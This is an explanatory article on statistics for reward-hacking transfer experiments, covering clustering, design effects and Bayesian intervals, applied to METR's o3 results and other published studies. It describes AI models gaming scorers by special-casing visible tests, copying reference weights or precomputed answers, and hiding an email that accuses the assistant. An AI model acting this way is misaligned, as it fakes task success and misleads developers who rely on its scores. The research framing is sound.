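# Statistical inference in reward-hacking transfer experiments with few environments and rare hacks

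## What a transfer experiment measures, and what counts as one observation

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, against the task's intent. It arises from reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, training can reinforce behaviour that raises the score without doing the task.

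In a small coding task, a model might have to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The scorer runs the function on five lists, which the model can see in a test file, and awards full marks if all five answers are right. The model writes a function that recognises those lists, returns the expected answers, and returns zero for any other list. The function earns full marks but cannot compute a median. Real cases are similar. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, cites a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on leading models that exploited visible test cases or the scoring system without doing the intended task.

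If training rewards the median trick, the model will probably repeat it wherever it can see the tests. Developers can deal with that by hiding the tests. A model that has learned to cheat in one place may also cheat more in places where nobody trained it to. This is called transfer, and it is harder to deal with because the model may exploit flaws that nobody has found yet. A transfer experiment measures whether transfer happens and how much.

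### The experiment, step by step

Researchers train a model in exploitable environments and compare it with a version that wasn't trained in them. An environment is a task setting with its own prompt format, tools and scorer, and it can supply any number of attempts. The comparison model can be the original model or a copy that went through the same amount of training in environments without the exploitable flaw. The copy gives a cleaner comparison because any training changes a model, and extra coding practice alone might change how often it hacks.

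The researchers then test both versions in held-out environments, which were not used in training and have exploitable flaws of their own. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can hack on one attempt at a problem and solve it honestly on the next. The researchers therefore sample many attempts and classify each as a hack or not, using an automatic check or a second model that reads the transcript. The hack rate is the share of attempts that are hacks. The transfer gain is the trained model's hack rate minus the comparison model's in the same held-out environment. If the trained model hacks in 35% of attempts and the comparison model in 2%, the transfer gain is 33 percentage points.

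### What is the sample size?

The data from such an experiment have several levels. A model usually attempts each problem several times, and each problem belongs to an environment. Several environments may share an exploit type, which is a class of hacks that work through the same flaw. For example, a Python environment and a database environment can both leave the expected answers in view. A training run is one complete training of a model, with a seed that fixes its random choices. Runs are crossed with environments, meaning that the model from every run is tested in every environment. The runs start from a base model, and a different base model might respond differently to the same training.

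In an invented study, researchers train one base model twice in exploitable environments, using a different seed each time. They then test the base model and both trained models in five held-out environments. Each environment has 20 problems, and each model attempts each problem five times, which makes 100 attempts per cell (one model in one environment). The table gives the number of hacks per 100 attempts, with the transfer gain averaged over the two training runs.

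| Held-out environment | Exploit type | Comparison model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Transfer gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions, tests in view | Special-casing the expected answers | 2 | 40 | 30 | +33 |
| Database queries, expected output in view | Special-casing the expected answers | 4 | 6 | 4 | +1 |
| Bug fixing, editable test file | Tampering with the scorer | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
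| Speeding up code, editable timer | Tampering with the scorer | 3 | 12 | 8 | +7 |
| Essays, with a language model as grader | Swaying the grader | 5 | 6 | 10 | +3 |
| Average | | 3 | 13 | 11 | +9 |

The hack rate rises from 3% to 12%, which a summary of the study would probably call a fourfold rise across 1,500 attempts. But the sample size could also be counted as 100 problems, 15 cells, five environments, three exploit types, two training runs or one base model. Each count is correct, but which one limits the precision of the result depends on the claim the authors want to make. Understanding why requires four standard ideas from statistics.

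### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 AI benchmark articles and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to Ulurmak and Kurban.

Suppose one cell consists of a model's 100 attempts in some environment, and the model hacks in 20 of them. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next.

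The standard error is how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if researchers repeated the study many times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language model tests, gives the usual formula for a yes-or-no outcome with observed rate p over n attempts, √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual method is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 12% to 28% in the example.

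The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Suppose the comparison model hacks in exactly 10% of attempts, a rate known from a very long series. If training had changed nothing, the chance of 20 or more hacks in 100 attempts would be about 0.002. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.002 does not mean that there is a 0.2% chance that training had no effect, because the calculation already assumes that it had none.

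Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance when an effect of a given size exists. With a baseline of 10% and 100 attempts, significance at the 0.05 level requires at least 16 hacks. A model with a true hack rate of 20% produces that many about 87% of the time. With 20 attempts, significance requires at least five hacks, and the same model produces that many about 37% of the time. A null result from the smaller study is therefore weak evidence that training did nothing.

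All four ideas refer to an imagined repeat of the study. So far, that repeat has meant fresh attempts by the same model in the same environment, and we have assumed that those attempts are independent. But five attempts at one problem tend to resemble each other, because an obvious loophole makes a hack likely every time. Careful analysts therefore use clustered standard errors, which let attempts within a group be correlated. The larger difficulty is defining what a repeat of the study would keep the same and what it would change.

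### These environments, or environments of this kind

The table could support the claim that these two trained models hack more than the comparison model in these five environments. It could also support a broader claim, more likely to appear in the study's title, that this kind of training raises hacking in this kind of environment.

For the claim about these five environments, a repeat of the study would use the same five, and only the chance outcomes of individual attempts would differ. Statisticians call this treating the environments as fixed. Combining the chance error of all 15 cells gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the average transfer gain of 9 points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.6 to 11.4, which is very strong evidence for this claim.

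To repeat the experiment as a test of the claim about environments of this kind, other researchers would build five environments of their own. The five in the table are therefore a sample, and the standard error must reflect how much the transfer gain varies between them. The gains are 33, 1, 1, 7 and 3 points. Their standard deviation is 13.6 points, and dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 6.1 points, five times the earlier figure. Even with the multiplier 1.96, which is too small for a sample of five, the interval runs from about −3 to 21 points and includes zero.

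Both calculations use the same data. The Python environment contributes 33 of the 45 points that go into the average gain, which would be 3 points without it. That is not a problem for someone who only wants to know about these five environments, because the Python environment is one of them and the models do hack there. But predicting the result in a sixth environment requires knowing how often environments like the Python one turn up, which is hard to estimate from five examples.

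More attempts do not help much. Miller works out why for benchmark questions, which he treats as draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and a model answers each of them K times. The variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is then

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance of the true success rates between questions and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Raising K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He adds that pooling all the answers, as if each were a separate draw, gives a wrong standard error.

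The same arithmetic applies when environments replace questions and the transfer gain replaces the score. In the invented study, chance differences between attempts account for only about 7 of the 186 squared points of variance between the five gains. A million attempts in every cell would therefore reduce the standard error only from 6.1 to about 6.0 points. Dividing the same 1,500 attempts among twenty environments with a similar spread of gains, at 25 attempts per cell, would reduce the standard error to about 3.2 points.

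The simple formula would be right if every attempt took place in a different environment. Each attempt would then sample a new environment, so 1,000 attempts would count as 1,000 observations. Transfer studies have far fewer environments than attempts, because building a realistic environment takes a lot of work and running another attempt takes little.

### The same dispute in psychology

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Experimenters would show a list of words to a group of people, time their responses, and run statistics that treated the people as a sample from a population and the words as fixed. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) retell his argument in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. Words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and an analysis has to account for both. For example, a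 difference in response times between nouns and verbs may come from a few unusual nouns in the list.

In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) imagine a brain-scanning paper with two possible titles. The first is that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The second is that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would choose the second, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first. They reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found that 63 called for generalisation beyond the particular stimuli, yet they knew of no primary study in the field that had modelled both participants and stimuli as samples. They also note that earlier work in other fields had found that ignoring the variation between stimuli can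 push the false-positive rate above 50% under realistic conditions.

Social psychologists did the same thing as language researchers. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, observed that studies in the field routinely use a few photographs of people to represent a whole racial group, and seldom account for the sampling of the photographs in the analysis. They showed substantial bias in analyses that ignore variation from either the participants or the stimuli, and proposed a statistical model that treats both as samples.

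The closest parallel to a transfer experiment is an exchange about a study of racial discrimination that had a huge number of observations at one level and a handful at another. Block and colleagues emailed more than 250,000 people under ten names that suggested a Black or a white sender. Senders with Black-sounding names received fewer replies (p < 0.0001). Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, reanalysed the data treating the names as a sample, and the p-value rose to 0.087 for the general public and 0.155 for elected officials. Reply rates varied about as much between names within one group as between the two groups on average. Mitterer concluded that ten names were too few to establish discrimination in this way, not that there was none. Block and colleagues answered in *Reply to Mitterer* (2022).

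Adding participants does not fix such a design. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, showed that when every participant sees the same stimuli, power generally does not approach 100% as the number of participants grows. It levels off at a ceiling that depends on the stimuli and may be low. More participants can even make an analysis that ignores variation between stimuli more misleading. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% when 16 participants saw 64 stimuli, and by 67% when 64 participants saw 16. Attempts in a transfer experiment correspond to participants, and there are usually far more than 64 of them.

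### Nobody draws environments at random

One objection to treating environments as a sample is that it assumes a population and a random draw from it, and transfer studies have neither. There is no list of all environments to draw from. Researchers build the environments they can think of or reuse public ones, and they favour environments where a hack is possible and easy to detect.

Psychologists made the same reply to Clark. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argued that the field had adopted misconceptions about the problem along with Clark's remedy. In lecture slides on that debate, Schuurman (2011) makes the practical argument that experimenters do not always choose their words randomly and independently. They match the words in one condition to those in the other, for example by length or frequency, and careful matching removes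 much of the variation that worried Clark.

A transfer experiment does this matching very well, since the trained model and the comparison model face the same environments. If hacking is easier in one environment than in another, the difference affects both models and largely drops out of the transfer gain. Variation in the gain itself remains. Barr and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a trial of two cat-food recipes over 56 meals and seven cats. Some cats eat more than others at every meal, and comparing the two recipes within each cat removes that difference. But a cat may also prefer one recipe, and the trial samples only seven cats' preferences, however many meals they eat. Environments correspond to the cats, and the Python environment in the table is like a cat with a strong preference. Barr and colleagues report that analyses that allow for differences in appetite but ignore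 differences in preference can have extremely high false-positive rates.

So the matching argument does not justify using the standard error of 1.2 points for the claim about environments of this kind. The objection about the missing population is stronger, but it does not justify that figure either. If the five environments are not a random sample, the standard error of 6.1 points covers only the uncertainty that would remain if they were. It leaves out any bias from how the researchers chose them. Environments picked because hacks show up readily in them will tend to give a larger gain than environments picked without regard to that, and no formula can detect this from the five numbers. Mitterer raised the same worry about names, since positive findings are easier to publish, which gives researchers a reason to use names that work.

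Research on the "risky shift", the finding that groups make bolder decisions than their members would make alone, shows the danger of reusing the same stimuli. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, recount that almost all the studies tested new participants on the same set of dilemmas, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. They recommend replicating with new, comparable stimuli, and often with more of them. For transfer experiments, this would mean new held-out environments, preferably built by people who did not build the old ones.

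Treating the environments as fixed is sometimes correct. If a company is about to deploy a model in exactly five settings and has tested it in those five, it doesn't need to generalize to a wider population, so the small standard error is appropriate. The same standard error is too small for a paper that draws conclusions about reward hacking in general.

Authors also generalise over more than environments. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni complains that psychology researchers model the differences between people but leave out those between stimuli, tasks and research sites, though they clearly mean their conclusions to hold for all of these. In the invented study, the phrase "training of this sort" covers other seeds as well as other environments. The two runs gave similar average gains, of 10 and 8 points, but two runs are too few to estimate the variation between seeds well. The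 study used only one base model, so it provides no information about how much the gain would vary between base models.

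## Hacks that cluster in a few tasks: METR's o3 tests and the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Published hack rates can be as uneven as the gains in the invented study above, where one environment out of five supplied most of the average gain. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 post, describes tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on two suites of tasks. o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks. Hacks were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a small suite of machine-learning research tasks, occurring in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run.

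An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, focuses on a task where METR had found a hack rate of almost 100%. The model must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) nearly the same. The scorer times the script and compares its weights with a reference copy, so a model can skip the training and copy the reference weights.

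METR offers several possible reasons for the gap between the suites. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the model used different supporting software. These are all features of a task or a suite, so they affect every attempt at it. METR also looked for hacks differently in the two suites, which may account for part of the gap.

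A single hack rate for o3 would depend mostly on the mix of tasks. With nine HCAST runs for every RE-Bench run, the pooled rate would be about 3.6%. With equal numbers of each, it would be about 15%, with no change in the model's behavior.

METR also ran o3 on a single task, Optimize LLM Foundry, 20 times with each of several prompts. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of the 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for o3's hacking rate on this task with this prompt is about 46% to 88%. For a claim about tasks of this kind, though, the 20 attempts amount to one observation, and we can't estimate a standard error across tasks from one task.

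Newer figures may also be averages over hacks concentrated in a few tasks. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. For each model, it measures the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios and averages those shares. The average was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest average was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five runs of each variant.

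An average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from one scenario where the model cheats in a fifth of runs and 24 where it never does, or from a small tendency to cheat in all of them. An average of 62.8% can't be as concentrated, because it requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. Clustering is therefore hardest to rule out when hack rates are low. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a published interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

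### A thousand attempts worth about sixteen

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts in each of ten environments. It hacks 60 times in one environment and never in the other nine. The pooled hack rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

The usual formula for a yes-or-no outcome gives a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94/1000), or 0.75 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5% to 7.5%, which looks precise.

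If the environments are treated as the sample, there are ten hack rates, one of 60% and nine of zero. Their standard deviation is 19 percentage points, and dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 6 points, eight times the earlier figure. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, is the square of the ratio between the two standard errors, which is 63.8 using unrounded values. Dividing 1,000 attempts by 63.8 gives an effective sample size of about 16.

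The design effect has a simple formula when each of G environments has the same number of attempts, m. Suppose each attempt's outcome has variance σ², two attempts in the same environment have correlation ρ, and attempts in different environments are uncorrelated. This ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between environments.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One environment contains m attempts and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its number of hacks is

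mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up G environments multiplies this by G, and turning the total into an average divides it by (Gm)². The result is

σ²/(Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent attempts, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size is the total number of attempts. If ρ is 1, all attempts in an environment have the same outcome, so the design effect is m and the effective sample size is the number of environments. In the example, a design effect of 63.8 with m = 100 implies a ρ of about 0.63. The effective sample size is somewhat above ten because the model does not hack on every attempt in the environment where it hacks.

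A small correlation can also produce a large design effect, because the formula multiplies it by the number of attempts. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 6 for 100 attempts per environment and 51 for 1,000. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of G/ρ, which is 15.8 in the earlier example.

### Miller's clustered formula

Real data rarely come in groups of equal size, and analysts don't know ρ in advance. The clustered standard error estimates the effect of the correlation directly. Miller writes it as

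SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the total number of attempts, s_ic is the outcome of attempt i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The triple sum runs over pairs of attempts in the same cluster. If both attempts in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

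Miller's formula squares the difference between each cluster's hack count and the count expected at the pooled rate. At the example's pooled rate of 6%, the expected count is six hacks per environment. The environment with 60 hacks is 54 above that, and each of the other nine is 6 below, so the squares add up to 54² + 9 × 6² = 3,240. Dividing by the square of the total number of runs, 1,000², and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. This is slightly less than 6 because Miller's formula lacks a correction for the number of clusters, explained below.

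Miller also gives a paired version for a transfer gain, which replaces each question's score with the difference between the two models' scores on that question.

Miller applied the clustered formula to Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP has several questions about each passage of text, and its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. With about 16 questions per passage, the DROP ratio implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.5 under the design-effect formula. But DROP has 588 passages, and a transfer study with ten environments has far less information about how much its clusters differ.

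### Why the formula fails with few clusters

Clustered standard errors are reliable with many clusters but tend to be too small with few. This is because the formula measures how far each cluster lies from the sample average, which the clusters themselves determine. In the example, the one environment with hacks raises the average from 0 to 6%, bringing it closer to that environment's own rate. The standard correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), here 10/9, which raises the standard error from 5.7 to 6 points.

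A larger problem is that the standard error is itself an estimate, and ten hack rates give only a rough idea of how much hack rates vary in general. The multiplier 1.96 is right only when the standard error is known almost exactly, so intervals that use it here are too narrow.

The worst case is when hacks are concentrated in a few environments, because a study may miss those environments altogether. Suppose that one environment in ten is exploitable, and that the model hacks in 60% of attempts there and never elsewhere. The true average hack rate is 6%. A study that draws ten environments at random has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of drawing no exploitable one. Its estimated hack rate and clustered standard error are then both zero, so its 95% confidence interval contains only zero and excludes the true rate. In nearly all other draws the interval contains 6%, so coverage (the share of intervals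 that contain the true value) is about 65%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses simulations to measure coverage, meaning how often each type of interval contains a model's true success rate. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the large-sample result that justifies the multiplier 1.96. In each experiment, they drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of the sizes 3, 10, 30 and 100, for a total of 80,000 datasets.

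With independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals from resampling the data (the bootstrap) also contained it less than 95% of the time. The usual interval has zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, and it can extend below 0% or above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues then simulated clustered questions. In small samples, neither the ordinary interval nor the clustered interval reached the intended coverage. Only a Bayesian model that includes the clusters reached it at every sample size. The researchers say they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. Econometricians have some, because they often study policies that vary across only a few states or regions, but the simulations did not test those methods.

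### Repairs from econometrics

The simplest fix is to replace 1.96 with a critical value from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. The degrees of freedom are G − 1, where G is the number of clusters, regardless of the number of attempts. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 2.26 with ten clusters, 2.78 with five, 3.18 with four, 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two. In the example with ten environments, the interval becomes 6 ± 13.6 points, or about −8% to 20%. The lower limit is uninformative because a hack rate cannot be negative.

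The jackknife recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn and bases the variance on how much the results differ:

variance = (G − 1)/G × Σ_g (estimate without cluster g − average of these estimates)²

The example's rate is zero without the hacked environment and 6.7% without any one of the others. From these ten estimates, the jackknife formula gives a standard error of exactly 6 points. For a plain average of equal-sized clusters, it always agrees with the corrected clustered formula. The two can differ when clusters are unequal in size or when the analysis adjusts for other variables, and the jackknife then tends to give the larger standard error. The leave-one-out estimates are also worth publishing because they show that the rate falls from 6% to zero without one environment, which is most of what matters about the result.

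The econometricians MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb recommend using the wild cluster bootstrap alongside jackknife standard errors. The bootstrap tests whether an average effect is zero by simulating data in which it is zero. For a transfer gain, the analyst calculates the t-statistic by dividing the average gain across environments by its clustered standard error. The analyst then flips the sign of each environment's gain at random, keeping all its attempts together, and recalculates the t-statistic. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated t-statistics at least as far from zero as the real one. The number of possible sign patterns limits how small the p-value can be. There are 1,024 patterns with ten environments but only 16 with four.

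If the comparison model in the example never hacks, the gains are 60 points in one environment and zero in the other nine. The naive analysis divides the average gain of 6 points by a standard error of 0.75, which gives a t-statistic of 8 and would reject the hypothesis of no effect with near certainty. The clustered t-statistic is 6/6 = 1, which gives a p-value of 0.34 with nine degrees of freedom. The wild cluster bootstrap gives a p-value of 1, because flipping signs never changes the size of the t-statistic. The clustered t-statistic would still be 1 if the other model hacked in all 100 attempts in that one environment, because the average gain and the standard error would both rise to 10 points.

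The 60 hacks in 100 attempts show that training raised hacking in at least one environment. The p-values do not reflect this because the sign flips treat a fall of 60 points as just as possible as a rise, even though a hack rate that starts at zero cannot fall. The ten environments do not establish how large the average gain is across environments of this kind.

None of these methods helps a study that happened to miss every exploitable environment. If all ten hack rates are zero, leaving out one environment or flipping signs changes nothing, and a larger multiplier still multiplies a standard error of zero. In the earlier calculation, where one environment in ten was exploitable, replacing 1.96 with 2.26 leaves coverage at 65%.

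### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values that are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the model.

Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model. Each environment t has its own hack rate θ_t, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The number of hacks in that environment, Y_t, is then like a count of heads from a biased coin:

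θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Y_t ~ Binomial(m, θ_t)

The average hack rate over all environments is θ, and d controls how similar their hack rates are. The variance of the beta distribution is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), so the intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1). The environments have nearly identical hack rates when d is large, and most have rates close to 0 or 100% when d is small. Bowyer and colleagues give θ a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and d an exponential prior with mean 1.

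To fit the model, they draw many pairs of θ and d from the priors and weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. They then compute the interval from the weighted values of θ. For the example with one hacked environment out of ten, it runs from a little under 1% to about 24%. Unlike the t interval, it excludes impossible values and extends further above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate because the study may have drawn too few exploitable environments. If there had been no hacks in any of the ten environments, the interval would still have reached almost 20%.

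There are good reasons to hesitate before using the Bayesian model as a default. The simulations drew their data from the same priors that the model used, which is the most favourable test possible. Bowyer and colleagues also examined other cases, including models they expected to do very well or very badly, and found that coverage was generally at least as good as that of the usual methods. But coverage averaged over many simulated studies does not measure how much the prior influences the result of any one study.

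With ten environments, the prior strongly influences the interval. A uniform prior for θ implies an expected hack rate of 50%, which is far too high for most models. Both it and a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 10%, are defensible, but using the Beta(1, 9) prior on the same data shrinks the interval in the example to about 0.5% to 16%.

The prior for d is also less neutral than it looks. It assigns a 63% probability to an intraclass correlation above 0.5 and only about a 1 in 8,000 probability to one below 0.1. This suits task sets like RE-Bench, where the model hacks every time on one task and much less on others. It is a poor prior for environments with similar hack rates, and a handful of environments may not provide enough data to overcome it.

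Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that informative priors can be arbitrary and can bias the result, so they prefer broad ones. With few clusters, though, even a broad prior partly determines the interval. A study that uses the model should therefore report the interval under at least two priors, and give the hack rate in each environment so that readers can try other priors.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

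The choice of method matters for *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a recent study of how to prevent hacks. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on realistic tasks with exploitable shortcuts. One task is to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 found the scorer's precomputed answers in a file and copied them.

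Thaman then hardened the tasks by removing such files, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step and protecting the scorer. The hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reported reduction of 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 6.6; p < 0.0001, Fisher's exact test). The success rate barely changed.

Fisher's exact test fixes the total number of hacks and counts the ways to divide them between the two conditions. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if hardening had made no difference. The test is called exact because it needs no large-sample approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it tends to be conservative in small samples. But it assumes that every attempt is independent, so if hacks come in clusters, the p-value can be far too small.

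#### What counts as an observation

The benchmark has four task families: data pipelines, log forensics, performance optimisation and reconstructing datasets from several files. Each has six steps. Every model attempted ten instances of each family, or 40 instances and 240 scored steps in total, plus 35 chains, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Thaman counts each separately scored step and each chain as one observation, which gives 275 observations per model and 3,575 for all 13 models in each condition.

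Those counts reproduce the published intervals if the observations are independent. With 3,575 observations in each condition and hack rates of 6.5% and 0.8%, the interval for the reduction is 4.8 to 6.6 points. For a model with no hacks in 275 observations, the upper limit is 1.3%, the figure Thaman gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. So the analysis treats all the observations as independent, though many share a model, a task family and even the same files.

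Some of the hack rates fit these counts less well. The overall rates of the 13 models average 4.6%, while the hardening comparison gives 6.5%. The four rates by family for DeepSeek-V3, which are between 0.4% and 0.8%, are also too small to be simple shares of the observations that Thaman describes. Even if all 35 of a model's chains belonged to one family, that family would have 95 observations, and a single hack would be a rate of 1.1%. Any recalculation from these rates is therefore approximate.

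#### Clustering by task and by model

Averaged over the models, the baseline hack rates in the four families are about 3.1%, 5.1%, 5.4% and 4.0%. Thaman gives the hardened rate only as a total, so recalculating the interval requires assuming how much hardening reduced hacking in each family. The simplest assumption is that it removed the same proportion of hacks in every family. The table scales the reductions to average 5.7 points and uses t critical values.

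| What the analysis treats as the sample | Number | 95% interval for the reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored steps and chains | 3,575 per condition | 4.8 to 6.6 |
| Task families | 4 | 3.5 to 7.9 |
| Models | 13 | 2.1 to 9.3 |

The reduction remains in every row. Clustering by family makes the interval about two and a half times as wide, partly because the multiplier for four clusters is 3.18. The intraclass correlation for families is only about 0.002, but each family has almost 900 observations per condition, so the design effect is still about 2.5.

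Clustering by model matters more, because the models differ much more than the families do. DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked in 13.9% of cases, and two Claude models never did. Hardening cannot reduce a rate of zero, so the average reduction depends heavily on which models are in the test. A particular model's baseline rate is therefore a better guide to what hardening would do for it than the average reduction is.

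Hacks may also concentrate in individual steps, which clustering by family would miss. For example, the answer file in the log task can only help with certain steps, and removing it blocks that shortcut for every model. The benchmark has 24 steps, each with about 130 observations per condition, ignoring the chains. If the intraclass correlation for steps were 0.05, the design effect would be about 7.5 and the interval would be roughly 3 to 8 points. Hack rates for each step would allow a proper calculation.

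#### When clustering narrows the interval

Thaman also compares two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, hacked 13.3 points more often than DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on example answers. The published interval, which assumes independence, is 8.9 to 17.4 points.

The gaps in the four families are 11.7, 13.2, 15.1 and 13.0 points. Treating these as four observations, with a t multiplier of 3.18, gives an interval of about 11.0 to 15.5 points, which is narrower than the interval that ignores clustering. With about 70 observations per family, chance alone would usually give the gaps a standard deviation of around 4 points, but theirs is only 1.4, so the families probably look more alike than they are. With only four clusters, the variation can easily be underestimated this much, so the wider interval is safer to report.

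The finding that models hack more on harder tasks calls for similar caution. All 13 models had higher hack rates on the harder versions, and Thaman reports a p-value below 0.001 from a test that treats the models as independent. They may not be, since five come from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and two each from Google and DeepSeek. All 13 also faced the same hard tasks, so an unusual feature of those tasks could have raised every rate.

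Thaman says the cost of episodes, $5 to $50 each, limited the number of runs. In the family-level calculation, doubling the runs within the same four families would narrow the interval for hardening from about ±2.2 points to ±2.0. Spreading the original number of runs over eight similar families would narrow it to about ±1.4.

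## Four held-out datasets: the GPT-3.5 study and its 2.6-fold rise

A transfer experiment may have as few environments as Thaman's benchmark has task families. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets that rewarded hacking, then tested it on four others. The headline result is that, on average, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on the test datasets as it had before training. The researchers called this the first study of whether reward hacking generalises.

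The training datasets reward mild dishonesty. In two of them, a person expresses an opinion or a mistaken belief, and the model scores well by agreeing. In another, a person asks about something that has changed without their noticing, and the model scores well by giving the answer they expect. The last is a quiz in which the model sees which wrong answer the grader will score highly.

The researchers designed the test datasets to offer more serious hacks:

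| Test dataset | Task | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Choose between two actions | Taking the unethical action because it wins a person's approval |
| Reward | Choose between two actions | Taking the unethical action because it earns a reward |
| Code selection | Choose the better of two programs, given three test cases, one of them wrong | Choosing a program that only recognises the test cases |
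| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that accuses the assistant of misconduct |

The researchers trained the model with expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. They first taught it to reason in a scratchpad that did not count toward the score. In each round, the model wrote five answers to every prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer. They used 100 prompts from each training dataset per round, so after 15 rounds the model had trained on 6,000 of its own answers. They gave it no examples of hacks during these rounds.

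Hacking rose on all four test datasets, by 1 percentage point on the email assistant dataset and up to 19 points on code selection. The baseline was the same model before expert iteration, so the increases include any general effect of extra training. That effect may not be small, because fine-tuning on honest answers also increased hacking in most settings in a separate experiment in the same study.

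### Four gains, two of them assumed

The study gives numbers for the smallest and largest gains but shows the other two only in a chart. The calculations below assume those two are 5 points for the approval dataset and 8 points for the reward dataset.

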